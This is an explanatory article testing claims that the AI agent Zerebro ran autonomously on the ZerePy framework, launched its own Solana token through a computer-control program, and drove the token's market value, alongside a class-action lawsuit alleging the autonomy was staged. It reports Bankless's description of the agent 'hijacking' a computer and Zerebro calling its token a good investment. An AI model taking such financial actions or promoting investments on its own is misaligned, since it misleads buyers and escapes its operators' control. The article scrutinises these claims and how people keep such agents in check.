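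Once the user types "start", the program repeats a cycle. It reads recent posts on the account's timeline and picks one of three tasks: writing a new post, replying to someone or liking a post. If the task needs text, a language model writes it and the program publishes it without human approval. In the early code, the program picks the task at random, in proportion to weights that the user has set, and the model does not influence the choice. The developers left a note in the code to add "agentic action selection" later.

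In Blorm's sample file, the program waits 900 seconds after each cycle and leaves at least 5,400 seconds between new posts. The three tasks have equal weights. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

cycles per day = 86,400 / 900 = 96

maximum posts per day = 86,400 / 5,400 = 16

chance of each task in one draw = 1 / (1 + 1 + 1) = 1/3

On average, the agent would post about 12 times a day, which is below the maximum. It cannot post again for five cycles after each post, and if the program draws "post" during that time, it immediately draws again. From the sixth cycle on, it has a one-in-three chance of posting each cycle, so it needs three tries on average and posts on about the eighth cycle, or every two hours. The day's other 84 cycles divide about evenly between replies and likes. This estimate assumes that every action succeeds and ignores the time the model takes to write.

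These values are samples, and Zerebro's own settings are unknown. An earlier sample file had a 60-second wait and a 900-second gap, which would allow up to 96 posts a day. Blorm later added an option to make an agent post less at night.

The early code also sends the model fixed instructions with every request for a post. The model must write pure commentary, avoid the words "AI" and "crypto", and promote no coins or projects apart from the agent itself. If Zerebro had similar instructions, its developers had left it free to say, as it did in a Telegram chat, that $ZEREBRO was a good investment.

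ZerePy's users supply the API keys, which are passwords that let a program use services such as X and OpenAI's models. Whoever holds the keys pays for the model and can cut the agent off. Pressing Ctrl+C also stops ZerePy's loop, whereas Ayrey had given his two Claudes that keystroke only as a safeword.

In a launch note on OpenSea, a marketplace for digital art, the team wrote that the framework's first version was for posting on social platforms and that blockchain actions would follow. In *ZerePy*, Huber (2024), one of the developers, describes a later feature that let an agent carry out a series of actions from a plain-text request, choosing each step based on the results of the last, and adds that agents could also run without human input. To let an agent make payments, the user had to enter a wallet's private key, the secret code that authorises transactions. The program could then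 spend money without asking each time, but the user still had the key and could empty the wallet.

ZerePy therefore makes it plausible that Zerebro posted for long periods unattended. Yu's team may still have sometimes chosen among drafts, as Ayrey did, or written posts by hand. According to the paper, the system logged its messages in Firebase, a Google database service. If Yu published that log, outsiders could compare what the model wrote with what appeared on X.

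### The token launch

Yu's boldest claim is that Zerebro created its own cryptocurrency. In Yu's account, people first gave it a Solana wallet with a small amount of SOL to cover transaction fees. Zerebro then used Self-Operating Computer, a free program from the company OthersideAI that lets a language model operate a computer. The program sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with a click or some typing, and the program carries this out and repeats the process. Yu writes that Zerebro used the program to fill in the form for a new token on the pump.fun website and submit the transaction, drawing on its searchable memory for information about Solana and pump.fun.

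A model could plausibly have launched the token in 2024, because the form is short and a person could restart the program after a mistake. But people normally start Self-Operating Computer by typing in an objective. Yu doesn't quote the objective and never claims that launching a token was Zerebro's idea. He also provides no screen recording or transaction number.

Yu's paper wrongly lists the total supply and distribution method among the settings that Zerebro specified on the form. Pump.fun gave every new token a supply of one billion and sold them all in the same way. Creators chose only such things as the name, symbol and picture. Yu or GPT-o1 may have written the passage from general knowledge of tokens rather than from a record of what happened.

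In *Complaint for Damages* (2026), Jonathan Beckwith, a Canadian who bought the token and later sued Yu and Cortes, traces its launch to a transaction on Solana's public ledger at 05:55:11 UTC on 25 October 2024. The wallet that created the billion tokens also bought about 153 million of them in that transaction. Eighty-six seconds later, another wallet, which pump.fun lists as the token's creator, bought about a million more.

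Yu mentions only one wallet and no purchase. Pump.fun's pricing formula shows what the 153 million tokens cost. The site priced a new token as if a pool held 30 SOL and 1,073 million tokens, and it kept the product of the two amounts constant:

30 × 1,073 = 35 × 919.7

Taking out 153.3 million tokens left 919.7 million, so the buyer had to pay 5 SOL, then worth less than $1,000. That is very little for 15% of the supply but far more than the wallet needed for fees, so somebody had evidently provided money for a purchase. The round sum suggests that the amount was chosen deliberately, but it is unclear from Yu's account whether a person or the model chose it.

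The ledger cannot settle who operated the computer. A transaction looks the same whether a person or a program clicked the button.

Bankless told the story more dramatically in the introduction to its interview, writing that the agent minted its token "by hijacking Jeffy's computer". Hijacking implies a lack of permission, but in Yu's version people supplied the wallet, the money and the software that controlled the mouse. If the launch did happen on Yu's computer, he could have watched each click and closed the program before the transaction went through. After that, nobody, including Yu, could delete the token from Solana.

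The evidence is better on who controlled the money afterwards. In the October paper, Yu listed trading on exchanges and voting in blockchain projects among Zerebro's future abilities. According to Beckwith, Cortes publicly identified one wallet as the development team's, and Yu later posted that he would testify that Cortes had used certain others. The founders disagreed about which of them was responsible, but both treated the wallets as belonging to people.

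### The token's market value

Yu reported a market value of $13 million in the paper dated 29 October 2024, four days after the launch. The undated, sponsored Blockworks article gives a value of more than $400 million. It lists ZerePy among future plans, so it was probably written before the framework's release on 21 December. Alea Research reported a peak of almost $700 million.

Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. With a billion tokens, a market value of $13 million means that the latest price was 1.3 cents per token, not that buyers had put in $13 million.

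Yu attributes the token's early rise mainly to Zerebro's memes and its engagement with online communities. The posts probably helped, but GOAT's success was also drawing buyers to similar tokens, and Yu doesn't try to separate the two effects.

Beckwith offers another explanation, alleging that the founders held about 17% of the supply and secretly traded with one another's wallets to make demand look stronger. In his most detailed example, ten wallets each received 22,991 tokens in one transaction on 25 November, traded heavily and sent the proceeds to the same wallet. The identical amounts make it likely that one person or group controlled all ten.

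This trading came almost a month after the $13 million figure, so it cannot explain the early rise. Beckwith's estimate of about $200,000 in profit per wallet also needs more support, because 22,991 tokens were worth only about $9,000 at a market value of $400 million. Repeated trading can earn more than the original stake, but he doesn't show how it earned that much. Still, if the founders were trading heavily in their own token, its later price is weak evidence of what Zerebro's posts achieved.

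### Art, music and business deals

Yu writes that smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, sold Zerebro's pictures without human intervention. Once somebody has set up a sale, a smart contract automatically transfers the item to whoever pays, even if a human made it. Zerebro's independence would depend on who made the earlier decisions, such as which pictures to sell, how many and at what price, and Yu doesn't explain who did.

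The Blockworks article also mentions "autonomous Bitcoin inscriptions", which are pictures or text stored in Bitcoin transactions, and transfers of art between blockchains. Software with access to a funded wallet can do both. The article does not identify who started or paid for these transactions.

Releasing music requires more human involvement. Spotify generally takes independent artists' music through distributors, whose customers have to open an account and confirm that they own the rights. Blockworks reports that Zerebro signed with Opaium, a music organisation whose members make decisions through a blockchain. A program cannot be a party to a contract under US law, so a person or company must have agreed to any contract with Opaium. Neither Blockworks nor Bankless explains how much of the lyrics, melodies or vocals the agent produced.

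Bankless mentions that Spotify removed Zerebro, but its summary gives no reason. Platforms as well as Yu's team could stop the agent, since any platform it used could close its account.

On 12 December 2024, Yu posted that Zerebro would begin validating on Ethereum, and Cortes promoted an article whose title said that the agent had "bootstrapped itself" into the job. An Ethereum validator is a computer that checks new transactions in return for payment. Its owner had to lock up 32 ether, worth over $100,000 at the time. Standard software does the checking automatically for every validator and doesn't need a language model. It would have been unusual for an agent to earn the deposit and decide to use it this way, but the posts that Beckwith reproduces don't show that Zerebro did either.

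Blockworks counts partnerships among the agent's autonomous actions. One, with the Solana company Sanctum, produced a token that serves as a tradable receipt for SOL locked up to help run the network. Others were with lending and trading services. Zerebro may have posted about these deals, but people almost certainly negotiated them. According to Beckwith, Cortes handled partnerships and the token's economics.

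### Beckwith v. Yu

Beckwith filed his lawsuit, No. 1:26-cv-01091, in federal court in New York on 9 February 2026. He wants to represent everyone who lost money on the token because of the founders' alleged conduct. His claims include fraud and false advertising.

He alleges that Yu and Cortes never had a working autonomous agent, a usable developer framework or AI models of their own. According to the complaint, Zerebro had no independent control over wallets or social media accounts and no self-directed memory. People had to configure, script and oversee everything it appeared to do, he alleges.

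To support the allegations about wallets, his lawyers cite transaction numbers that anyone can look up. They offer much less evidence about the agent itself, and cite no server logs, internal messages or testimony from people who worked on it. They write that only the founders had access to the model, its weights and its internal tools, which means the lawyers could not have examined them.

The public code contradicts Beckwith's allegation that ZerePy's repositories are little more than placeholders, with no installer or documentation for developers. In an early version, the two files that contain the posting loop and the user commands run to almost 800 lines, and with the rest of the code they cover each step from reading a timeline to publishing a reply. Blorm also published installation instructions and a version that runs in a web browser. Huber reports that more than 500 people had bookmarked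 the project on GitHub, which hosts the code, and that several programming contests had used it. Huber helped build ZerePy and so has an interest in presenting it well, but anyone can inspect the code.

A working framework doesn't prove that Zerebro ran on it, or that Yu told the truth about the token launch. It is also irrelevant to Beckwith's allegation that Zentients, the planned website for making agents without programming, never opened.

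The allegation about the agent is more plausible in its narrower form. ZerePy's agents needed people to configure them, as any agent does. The dispute is over whether someone at Yu's end regularly chose, corrected or wrote what Zerebro posted. Beckwith asserts that people had to intervene directly but gives no example of a post that a person wrote or approved. He also acknowledges that the project released music and AI-generated content, though he dismisses it as marketing.

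Yu has come closest to a public defence in posts blaming Cortes, and at one point "third-party hackers", for some of the wallets. Those posts concern the money, not whether the agent worked. ABA Journal's *Crypto founder who allegedly staged his death is at center of class* reported the filing without a response from either founder. It is unclear whether they have answered the complaint since, and no court is known to have ruled on the allegations. If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, Beckwith could ask for Zerebro's message logs and any record of the session in which it supposedly made its token.
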